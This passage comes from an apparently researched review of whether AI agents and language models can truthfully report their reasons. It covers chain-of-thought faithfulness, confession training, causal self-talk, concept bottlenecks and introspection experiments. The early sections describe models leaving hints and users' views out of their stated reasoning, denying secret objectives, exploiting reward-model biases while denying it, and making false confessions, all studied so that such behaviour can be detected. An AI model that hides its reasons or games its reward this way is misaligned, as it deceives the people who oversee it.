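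Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and suggests that plainer hints, a looser standard or an updated model may explain the gap. The models in Young's test were fairly open about the stolen answer key, so neither result fits the simple account that models hide whatever would displease a judge. However, that hint explicitly told them to use the information.

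People who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in the written reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time and in the final answer 28.6 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of the user's opinions, a more everyday case than the artificial one of hints in exam questions. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's views, either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. This evidence came in the user's message or through a tool, as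 if the model had looked up the user's files.

Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's views. If a fraction $F$ of answers agree with those views, and the reasoning states the decision in a fraction $V$ of these, the rate of silent agreement is

$$F\,(1-V)$$

With $F = 0.5$ and $V = 0.6$, for example, one answer in five agrees with the user without stating the reason. All 15 models were more open about plain summaries than about raw material, and more open about the user's message than about the tool. Agreement without a stated reason was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with the tool than with the user's message.

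Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points. Telling them to name the source of everything relevant narrowed the gap for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because silent agreement became more common when the evidence was in the user's message.

These rates probably overstate concealment. Each question had two sides, and between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers agreed with the user, so some must have agreed by chance. In those cases, an explanation that left out the user's views was accurate, because they hadn't influenced the answer. If evidence from a tool influenced fewer answers than the user's views did, chance agreement alone would make the models look less open about the tool evidence.

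Models also omit reasons when nobody plants a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with different arguments. Reasoning models were inconsistent less often than other models, but it still happened.

### Training models to admit things

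If a false explanation earns reward because it pleases the judge, developers can reward honesty separately. According to Dietz and colleagues, Joglekar and colleagues did this in 2025 by training models to write a confession after the main answer. The reward for the confession depends on its honesty, not on how well the model did the task. In the two-door example, the judge's 0.9 for the pleasing answer would no longer affect what the agent confesses. Dietz and colleagues report that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. Someone still has to decide which confessions are honest, and the vault problem returns if they cannot see what the model did or why.

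Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. The researchers then gave the original and trained models long tasks with an objective to keep confidential, such as obtaining a user's email address while tutoring them. When questioned, the original model always denied having such an objective. The trained model's admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean that it admitted every hidden objective and never reported one it didn't have. It also revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

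In a variation on this experiment, Li and colleagues picked hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, so it presumably believed that answer. Training it to call the answer false, which was correct, mostly failed to make it more open about its secret objectives. Training it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, worked much better. The model seems to have learned something about reporting its beliefs, beyond a habit of giving correct verdicts.

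However, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by rereading them. In one test, the trained model answered questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected the secret objectives nearly as well as in its own tasks, so those reports were accurate but not grounded. The training also made the model less likely to follow its developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, with compliance falling from 72 to 61 per cent, so some of its new openness may come from weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet. The trained model admitted more, but it pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before.

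Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models derived from 14 others, each of which researchers had trained to have a hidden trait. How often they confessed varied greatly with the trait and the wording of the question. A control model made a specific and sinister confession even though it was derived from a model with no hidden trait. Rewarding admissions without checking them could make this worse, because a false confession would earn as much reward as a true one.

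Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to do the reporting instead of the main model. These weights stay off while the model answers, then switch on to review what it wrote. They cannot affect the answer, and the main model never receives the review.

They tested the reviewer on a model trained to exploit a list of invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to exploiting the biases. With the weights, the best version flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3 per cent of the others. Some reviews gave the actual reason, for example that the model had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favoured such details. An ordinary copy of the underlying model, reading these answers as an outsider, flagged only 46.1 per cent of those that exploited a bias.

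That outsider did not have the list of biases, so the comparison does not show that the reviewer could tell why the model wrote a particular answer. The reviewer may have recognised the biases in the text, as anyone with the list could. The most accurate version scored 96 per cent overall, but it processed the whole conversation again with the extra weights switched on, which altered the internal states. Versions that worked from the unaltered states scored 84.8 and 87.3 per cent.

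Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the reviews depended on surface cues. They paired a smaller model's answers with the wrong instructions, so that a reviewer relying on the instructions would make mistakes. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when the reviewer had trained on its own model's answers and was judging them, and by 4.5 points when the answers came from a different model, whose reasoning the reviewer could not have known. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning, and call the estimate approximate. The two sets of answers came from different models, so part of the difference could also reflect how useful each model's instructions were as cues.

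## What an agent's internals need for a true report

Rewarding an agent for honesty does not help if its internals do not store the reason for its action or do not pass that reason on. The two-door agent can print "lamp 0.80, left 0.76, right 0.24" because it has a handful of labelled variables and acts on them directly. Most learning agents are neural networks containing thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers, so engineers have to design them to give true reports.

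### Five requirements

To give a true report, the agent needs an internal state that records the reason for its choice. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that loses reward near a staircase and so learns to take another route. After training, all it retains about the stairs is a lower value for the route past them. A longer distance or a locked door could also have lowered that value, so the robot can report that its own route is worth more, but not that it was avoiding the stairs.

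A general description of an agent cannot by itself explain a particular result. *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (Sushri, Dass and colleagues, 2024) describes adding self-explanation to VERA, a teaching program in which students model ecosystems. ChatGPT answers questions using a hand-written account of VERA's tasks, methods and knowledge. The account explains how VERA runs a simulation, but it stays the same whatever a student does.

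The agent also needs a way to include the reason in its report. In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022) review assistive devices, such as artificial limbs, that act on learned predictions. Users consistently said they did not trust the devices when these predictions were hidden, but users of one system that displayed its raw predictions understood it and worked with it successfully.

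The state behind the report must also help choose the action. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tried to recover their robot's lost reasons by training an extra model for each source of reward, such as the stairs or the goal. These models produce explanations like "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs", and people who read them predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who read other standard explanations. But the extra models play no part in choosing the agent's actions, so they don't meet this requirement.

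The models also estimate something the agent does not, because each model's training formula assumes that the agent will later seek out that model's own source of reward or penalty. The stairs model therefore measures the influence of the stairs as if the agent were heading for them, when the agent is planning to stay away.

The report has to use concepts the listener understands. For example, a robot might truthfully report that the learning rate of its prediction number 4,112 has dropped to 0.003. An engineer might infer that a sensor is failing, but most people wouldn't know what the report meant.

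Finally, people need to be able to check the report by changing the part of the agent it describes. Resetting the two-door agent's lamp weight is a good test because it changes nothing else in the agent. In a network that uses the same connections to judge the lamp and steer the arm, the same test might change the report and also make the arm miss both doors. The original report could still be true, but nobody could confirm it this way.

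### Why a decoder is not enough

Engineers often get reports from a network by adding a decoder, a smaller network that learns to read some fact from the main network's internal state. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, explain why its output may have nothing to do with the agent's reasons. They describe an agent with a memory $m_t$ that it updates after each observation $x_{t+1}$ and uses to choose its actions:

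$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1},\,m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h(m_t)$$

Here $f$ is the updating rule and $\pi_t$ gives the probability of each action. The decoder reads $m_t$ and produces a message $z_t$, which shows what information the memory contains. This may be more than $h$ uses. For example, the two-door agent's camera might record each door's colour in the agent's memory. A decoder could then name the colours perfectly even if they never affected the agent's choice.

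An obvious repair is to feed the message back to the agent with its next observation:

$$m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\,m_t)$$

The message can now affect later actions, but the agent gains nothing by using it, because everything in the message came from the agent's memory. Using it can also do harm, since Roy and colleagues draw each message at random from the decoder's probabilities. Suppose the memory gives a 90 per cent chance that an object is in one room and splits the rest evenly among three others. An agent that goes to the most likely room is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that follows the message is right about 81 per cent of the time. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for depending on the message, and somewhat favours ignoring it.

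### Causal self-talk

Roy and colleagues make the message useful by taking away the memory that makes it redundant. At some points in training they replace the current memory with an earlier one, $m_{t'}$, but keep the current message:

$$m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\,m_{t'})$$

The agent has now lost what it had learned since time $t'$, and the message is its only way to recover it. If it has forgotten which of four rooms contains an object, it must visit 2.5 rooms on average to find the object, but with a correct message it can go straight to the right room. Training now favours a network that acts on its own messages.

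They call the method causal self-talk and tried three versions, which set the agent different goals after a reset:

- **Reward (CST-RL).** The reset happens during live play, with a 3 per cent chance at each step. The agent carries on from there and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can.
- **Memory reconstruction (CST-MR).** The reset happens only in recordings of earlier play. Training penalises the squared distance between the memory that the agent rebuilds from the message and the memory it really had.
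- **Policy distillation (CST-PD).** This version also uses recordings. It penalises any difference between the action probabilities after the reset and the agent's original ones, both at that step and for a stretch afterwards.

Policy distillation aims most directly at a true report, because the message has to reproduce what the agent was going to do anyway. The reward version favours any message that earns more reward, whether or not it describes the agent's original plan. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the two aims coincided in their experiment but may not elsewhere.

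### The duck experiment

They tested the method in a simulated building with a middle room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with one of four made-up names: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts each trial in the middle room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It can learn a duck's name only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent gets a reward if it touched the right one. The names have a 10 per cent chance of being shuffled between trials, so the agent does best if it remembers where each name was and updates its memory when it finds a change.

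The messages express these beliefs either as a room for each of the four names or as a sentence giving the room of the duck the agent has to find. The decoder learned both forms from labels that gave the ducks' real positions.

Roy and colleagues measured two properties they call correlational and causal faithfulness. Correlational faithfulness is accuracy, measured by how much probability the agent's message in the middle room gives to the room it visits next. To measure causal faithfulness, they began each trial by inserting a message that placed the wanted duck in a random room, then recorded how often the agent went there next.

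With messages about all four names, self-talk was about as accurate as an ordinary decoder. The two differed on the causal test, which an ordinary decoder cannot pass because nothing connects its message to the agent's later actions. Feeding the message back without resetting the memory raised the result only slightly above chance, whereas all three versions of self-talk raised it substantially. Every agent earned a similarly high reward, with or without self-talk.

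Results were weaker when the message was a sentence. The reward version still had a strong effect and policy distillation had a moderate one, but memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to improve causal faithfulness. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences may have done worse because each covered one duck instead of four.

In a final test, they shuffled the names before every trial and inserted messages giving the correct positions. The agents trained with self-talk could use these messages to earn reward, and the reward version used them best. People could therefore steer the agents through the same channel that carried the agents' reports.

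### Limits of the duck results

Roy and colleagues combined the inserted messages with a memory reset, which they say their set-up needs for an effective intervention. The test therefore shows that an agent without the relevant memories acts on its message. In ordinary play the agent has both, and it may rely on its memory and barely use the message. The accuracy scores can't show whether this happens, because a message the agent barely uses could be just as accurate. They propose resetting the memory to more recent points, so that the agent learns to combine a changed message with what it still remembers.

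Another problem is that the decoder was trained on labels giving the ducks' real positions, which are not always where the agent's behaviour implies they are. If the agent's memory contained evidence of a shuffle but the part that chooses actions failed to use it, the decoder might name the right room while the agent walked to the wrong one.

The method also requires the message to contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour, because a full reset erases everything else. The positions of four ducks fit in a short message, but Roy and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for more complex environments. They also leave open how well self-talk would work with few labels, or in situations the labels did not cover.

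The messages express the agent's beliefs about the world, but not its goals, plans or model of how the world works. "The gavagai is in that room" explains the agent's route only to someone who knows it was looking for a gavagai. Beliefs can be a poor guide to reasons even when the goal is obvious. When the two-door agent doubts the lamp but still opens the lit door, a message expressing only that doubt wouldn't explain the choice.

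### Forcing decisions through words and concepts

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have since applied a similar constraint to language models. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, they trained a model to write out its reasoning and then answer from that text alone, without seeing the question again. Its accuracy rose from 19.6 to 57.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.1 to 79.9 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On average it scored within about 3 to 4 percentage points of a version without the restriction. Other models could also use its written reasoning, which suggests that the text was not a code only the original model could read.

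In this design, the model writes the text first and its answer depends on that text, so the text is a cause of the answer. But the text may not explain why the model wrote it. A hint in the question could lead the model to choose one line of reasoning over another, even if the hint never appears in the text.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) uses resets to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning. The model works in chunks, and reinforcement learning teaches it to end each chunk with a written state that lets it continue without the earlier text. The agent in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) writes an assessment of its progress before every action, but it can still see the full history. The assessment may influence the action, but the set-up does not force the action to depend on it. A decoder that feeds its message back has the same weakness.

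*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents an agent that imitates people and periodically generates a compressed description of its own recent behaviour. The agent infers this description from its behaviour, as an outside observer would, but the description then guides what the agent does next.

Another approach makes the agent choose its actions based on a list of concepts that people can read. *LICORICE* (2024) builds such agents, and in one example, changing only the concept of whether a door was open or closed changed what the agent did. *Prism* (2026) applied the same test to an agent that plays Go. Overriding the concept the agent had assigned to a position changed its move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 interventions. The agent did not necessarily ignore its concepts in the other 30.6 per cent, since two concepts can lead to the same move.

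These agents meet the requirement that the reported state help choose the action, but someone has to supply or interpret the concepts. In *Prism*, removing a concept labelled C16 cut the agent's win rate against a standard Go program from 100 to 51.8 per cent. C16 was clearly important, but "because of C16" would not explain a move to anyone who did not know what C16 stood for.

Roy and colleagues object that structures of this kind interfere with the agent's design and often conflict with performance. *Prism* found no measurable loss of performance, at least in its own game. The choice of concepts can matter a great deal. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picked concepts by their effect on the agent's decisions, then corrected the agent's readings of a random subset to the true values. After correction, the reward was 87 per cent higher than with other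 ways of picking concepts in MiniGrid, a maze-like task, but only 0.5 per cent higher in a boxing game.

### Rules and chains of goals

Some older systems gave true explanations without any special training. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, diagnosed infections using several hundred rules that its developers had written with doctors. If a doctor asked why it needed a test result, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and it could also list the rules behind a conclusion. The rules produced the conclusion, used medical terms, and were easy to change one at a time, so MYCIN met all five requirements. It could not explain why a rule was correct, because the rules left out the medical knowledge that justified them.

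An agent that learns its own rules can also have trouble explaining its preferences. Rörbeck (2022), in *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, considers SOAR, a design for a general agent that stores its skills as rules. SOAR could easily report which rule led to an action, but it would struggle to explain why it had come to prefer that action, because it tunes its preferences by reinforcement learning, which leaves little trace of how they arose.

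Rörbeck proposes that a self-explaining system needs causal knowledge, the ability to inspect and revise what it knows, estimates of its own confidence, and reasoning. All four help. For example, a system without causal knowledge might offer a coincidence as a reason. But a system could have all four and still confabulate, because none of them requires that the knowledge the system cites produced its action.

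AERA, an architecture that Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues developed, largely avoids this problem because it plans with the same small causal models that it can cite. Each model links one pattern to another that should follow from it. AERA runs a model forwards to make a prediction and backwards to get from a goal to an action.

In Rörbeck's example, AERA controls a robotic arm and has to move a sphere to position 15. It works back from that goal to the subgoal of having its hand at position 0, and from there to the command "move hand by −25". If asked why it moved, it could follow the same steps in reverse and say that it had to reach position 0 to move the sphere. This explanation would be grounded, and anyone who knew the words "hand" and "sphere" could understand it.

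Developers currently read these chains with a separate display program. Rörbeck calls it "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if someone gave it that goal. A chain gives only part of the answer to a contrastive question, such as why AERA moved left and not right. AERA simulates several plans and picks the most promising, so to answer fully it would also need a record of how it compared them.

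The computer scientist Pei Wang designed NARS, which stores its knowledge as logical statements such as "a robin is a bird". Each statement has a frequency, which records how often the evidence has supported it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. A user can ask NARS what it believes and how strongly, and what tends to come before an event.

One event can come before another without causing it. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, and NARS could cite it in answer to a question about storms. Rörbeck notes that such an answer is a causal explanation only if the earlier event caused the later one. To explain its own choices, NARS would also need statements linking each choice to the beliefs that produced it.

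### Predictions as reasons

Some agents represent what they know as a large set of predictions. Each prediction is a general value function, which forecasts the discounted total of some signal if the agent behaves in a certain way:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,C_{t+k+1}$$

Here $C$ is the signal and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the signal is reward, the forecast is an ordinary expected return. The signal could also be the current in a motor or the reading from a bump sensor, so an agent can have separate forecasts for many aspects of its future.

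Kearney and colleagues distinguish what a prediction is about from why it has a certain value. The signal, the behaviour and the time span show what it is about. If the prediction is a weighted sum of the agent's raw inputs, the weights also show why it has that value. If a neural network transforms the inputs first, the weights no longer have a clear meaning. Such an agent might be able to say "I expect to hit something soon if I keep going" but not explain why.

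An agent can monitor its own learning. Kearney and colleagues describe agents that track how much their estimates vary, how fast they are improving, and whether an error is larger than the usual noise. Such an agent could truthfully say that it was unsure or surprised if someone had translated those signals into words.

These predictions explain an action only if the agent used them to choose it. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, guarantee this by design. Their agent predicts several named features of its own future behaviour and calculates the value of each action from those predictions alone:

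$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\hat Q_F$ is the list of predictions for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat C$ is a learned function that combines them. In a spacecraft-landing game, the features include distance to the landing site, tilt and engine use. The agent can explain that it fired an engine because it expected less tilt.

Lin and colleagues measure each feature's contribution by gradually changing the predictions for the rejected action into those for the chosen one and adding up the feature's effect on the value along the way. The contributions always sum to the difference in value between the two actions. For a short explanation, they keep the smallest set of favourable features that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. If the contributions are +5, +3, +1 and −4, the explanation needs only the first feature, but if the last contribution is −6, it needs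 the first two.

Contributions that add up correctly can still mislead. If the value is the product of two features, and both rise from 0 to 1, the method gives each feature half the credit. Yet resetting either feature to 0 would remove the entire gain, not just half of it as a listener might expect.

The agent also depends on people to choose good features. Lin and colleagues point out that a single feature equal to the reward would be enough for learning but would explain nothing. Later methods also need people's help. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns causes and effects without expert help, but someone must first divide the environment into variables. *CausalXRL* (2026) relies on experts to specify the concepts in its causal explanations.

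### Splitting the reward into named parts

A simpler method keeps a separate value for each kind of reward and adds the values together to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In the Tiger problem, for example, when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening a door has an expected value of +5 from the gold and −50 from the tiger. Listening gives a reward of −1. The agent could therefore say that it listened because the danger from the tiger outweighed the gold.

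Suppose the agent then hears the tiger on the right twice. For the left door, the expected gain from the gold rises to about 9.7 and the expected loss to the tiger shrinks to about 3. The agent can report that the danger is now small, but the two numbers do not show that the sounds reduced it. In the original two-door problem, both doors offer the same kind of reward, so splitting the reward by kind adds nothing and the explanation can never include the lamp. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) adds that this method does not show when the agent expects each reward.

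Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions about what to attack in a strategy game and then described how it worked. One group saw bars showing the value of each of six kinds of reward, another saw maps of which parts of the game most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

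The bars also exposed a mistake. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy and would attack a friend only if it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the random exploratory moves the agent had learned from during training. Only eight participants noticed the problem, all of whom had seen the bars. The bars were useful here because they accurately showed a bad estimate that was affecting the agent's choices.

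Splitting the reward need not make learning worse. Researchers used the technique to speed up learning before they used it for explanation, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that agents learned comparably well with and without it in a simulated driving task.

### Success probabilities

Expected values mean little to most people, so some researchers turn them into probabilities of success. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, use this formula, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits:

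$$\hat P_s \approx (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}+1\right)$$

Here $R$ is the largest available reward and $\sigma$ is an allowance for chance. In a task with one reward at the end, $Q$ is roughly $R\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps remaining. The formula therefore converts an estimated distance from the goal into a number that looks like a probability.

In one experiment, a simulated drone searched for a mailbox. Near one corner of the search area, it could explain that it went left because left had a 97 per cent chance of success and right had only 88 per cent. This explanation is grounded, because the figures come from the values that determined the action, and it ranks the two actions correctly, but it doesn't include the reason left was better.

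The formula's numbers can be far from the truth. In a single round of the two-door problem, the real chances of reward are 76 per cent for the left door and 24 per cent for the right, but with $\sigma = 0$ the formula gives 94 and 69 per cent. Changing $\sigma$ would not fix this, because it scales both figures by the same factor.

Schroeter and colleagues identify another flaw. The formula cannot handle negative values, so they first rescale the values in each situation to run from just above zero to the maximum reward. After this rescaling, an agent that had failed to learn the task could still report a high chance of success for its best action.

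### Does general learning require explanations?

Engineers had to add most of these abilities on purpose. Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argues that any agent able to learn in general, without a teacher, must already generate explanations for its own use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general learner meets things that its designers did not foresee, so it has to form new hypotheses about them.
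2. Many of these hypotheses will be wrong or will conflict with one another.
3. To decide which to keep, the learner has to work out which of its existing knowledge is relevant, and nobody can specify that in advance.
4. Deciding therefore involves weighing arguments for and against each hypothesis, and a coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.

Thórisson concludes that general learners need reasoning, knowledge of causes and some ability to inspect what they know. If an agent had all three, engineers would have much less to add before it could explain itself.

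Thórisson argues that a rabbit avoiding danger in a forest uses explanations, though they need not be in words or available to the rabbit for any other purpose. This is his answer to the objection that animals learn well without explaining anything. The same objection can be made about neural networks, but he argued in 2021 that they were not general learners in his sense, because they stopped learning after one long training session and could not revise separate pieces of their knowledge.

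The reply about the rabbit saves the hypothesis by stretching the meaning of "explanation". AIXI compares hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict better. If this arithmetic counts as explaining, AIXI explains things to itself at every step, yet nothing connects its reasoning to what it says. If it does not count, AIXI learns generally without explanations. Thórisson could fairly respond that his argument concerns learners with limited memory, which cannot consider every hypothesis as AIXI does, but then his conclusion does not apply to universal learners in general.

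The experimental evidence favours a weaker claim, that explanations can help an agent learn. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) cites several studies in which agents that used explanations, descriptions or subgoals performed and generalised better than purely neural ones. In the duck experiment, however, agents earned about the same reward with or without self-talk. This result comes from one simple task, so it cannot refute a claim about general learners, but it shows that an agent can learn a task well without being able to report its reasons.

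Thórisson's argument also concerns explanations of whatever the agent is learning about, which will mostly be the outside world. A rabbit could work out why foxes wait near the stream without knowing why it had just run left instead of right.

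## Whether language models have access to what drives their answers

The two-door agent would have to learn from scratch which explanations people accept. A language model has already learned from text in which people explain many kinds of choices, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it does, whether or not it has access to what caused its answer. If it recommends a flat and says the reason is the natural light, it may be reporting one of its internal states or repeating what people usually say about flats.

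Language models are still useful subjects, because researchers can question them in words, change their internal states and check whether their reports change too. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns a long list of numbers into a new one. These lists are the model's internal states. Researchers can read the numbers, but the numbers have no labels, and nothing in them obviously corresponds to AIXI's weighted hypotheses.

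A language model can use common sense to report its reasons accurately, without access to what drove its answer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had models from the Qwen3 family make choices on behalf of fictional characters, then asked how much each consideration had counted. Before any special training, all but the smallest described their choices more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models used the same common sense to choose and to describe the choice. A test of access therefore needs reasons that nobody could guess from human text.

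### Random preferences

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues designed such a test in 2025. Singh and colleagues, who doubt most claims about introspection in language models, call its finding the most carefully controlled positive result in the field.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of the same kind, such as flats, refrigerators or holidays. Every option has five numerical attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, which determines how much they like or dislike more of it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that followed from these weights, but never showed the models the weights.

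The models learned the preferences well. Weights fitted to their later choices correlated with the instilled ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations that showed none of these choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Their answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions of the models without this training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result.

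A second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that the examples did not cover. It also raised the correlations for preferences that nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

These reports were fairly accurate but may not have been grounded. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that the training could have given the models stored facts about the preferences, which they retrieve when asked without drawing on whatever makes the choices. These facts would be a side copy, like the second set of weights in the two-door agent. The reports also don't meet a strict standard of privileged access, because an outsider could estimate the same weights by sampling enough of a model's choices, as the researchers did.

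### Good choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues, who include Plunkett, repeated the experiment on models whose internals they could inspect. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who has to choose between washing machines. The value to him of a machine $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the machine's $i$-th attribute, such as its noise or its price. The fraction is the attribute's position between the lowest and highest possible values, and $p_i$ is the random weight. Suppose the weight is −100 for noise and −20 for price, and two machines differ only in those attributes. If one is quieter by a quarter of the possible range, it scores higher whatever the two prices are, because it gains 25 points on noise and can lose at most 20 on price.

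The researchers trained the models only to make choices. They then compared three sets of weights: those they had instilled, those that best fitted each model's choices, and those the model reported in a fresh conversation. They call the match between the last two "faithfulness", by which they mean accuracy.

In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the match between instilled weights and choices was already 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but the match between reports and choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the match between weights and choices had risen to 0.92 and the match between reports and choices to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never recovered the accuracy they had before training. In two of them, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues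 cannot fully explain.

The delay may not be general. Gemma 4, a model from another family, showed no delay. In each training run, its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed inaccurate. Even Qwen3-32B gave comparatively accurate reports throughout training when the researchers let the same partly trained versions write out their reasoning before answering. A model that reasons at length might work out a character's preferences by imagining some choices, which would be a form of self-prediction, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

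To find where the model stored the preferences, the researchers removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another. The model has 64 layers, and the preferences appeared to be stored five or six layers earlier in the version that gave accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model already has machinery for putting things into words, which can use a preference only if an early enough layer supplies it.

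Researchers tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that gave inaccurate reports after ordinary training. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers to change, but were no better than chance, and sometimes worse, when they allowed only later layers to change. This is good evidence that a model can act on a reason and still be unable to report it because the reason is in the wrong layers.

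### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

To test whether the reports were grounded, Atkinson and colleagues looked in 32 pairs of models for overlap between the internals behind choices and those behind reports. Both models in each pair learned the same new character's preferences through a small set of additional weights, and all of the models chose well. One model in each pair was built on the version of Qwen3-32B that gave accurate reports, and the other on the earlier version that did not.

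The researchers gradually switched on the additional weights and calculated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two lists of scores, $a$ and $b$. They then measured the similarity of the lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for choices and reports, and 0 if a part's importance for one is unrelated to its importance for the other. It averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

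These scores only estimate causes, so the researchers also kept the few components that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the full effect, which favours a shared cause over a side copy.

Every accurate model in this comparison was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so the overlap could come from something else that changed between versions. A fairer test looks only at the earlier version, whose accuracy varied from character to character. There, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197 across 100 characters, which Atkinson and colleagues call "a sign of life". The lower end of the margin of error was close to zero.

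The scores also overlap too much to show whether any single model's reports are grounded. Some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores, and Atkinson and colleagues say these models may be correct confabulators, which give the right weights through an unrelated process.

Even when a model's choice and its report share a cause, the shared state may represent only a fact about a character, such as "Gregor Samsa hates noise". A model that reports this fact resembles AIXI when it states which door the lamp marks. The report would still be a good answer to why the model picked the quiet machine, but it would not show that the model can describe how it weighed the noise against the price.

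### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Another way to test for access is to see whether an outsider can report on a model as accurately as the model itself. The simplest outsider reads only the text. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, after writing a sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song and colleagues tested this result and found that the model generally reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence, whatever the true setting, and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model given the same prompt and sentence identified the temperature just as well.

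Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model reads sentences labelled according to its own internal states and then predicts the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, and it predicted the labels as well as the model did or better. When they switched to labels that still depended on the model's internal states but were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

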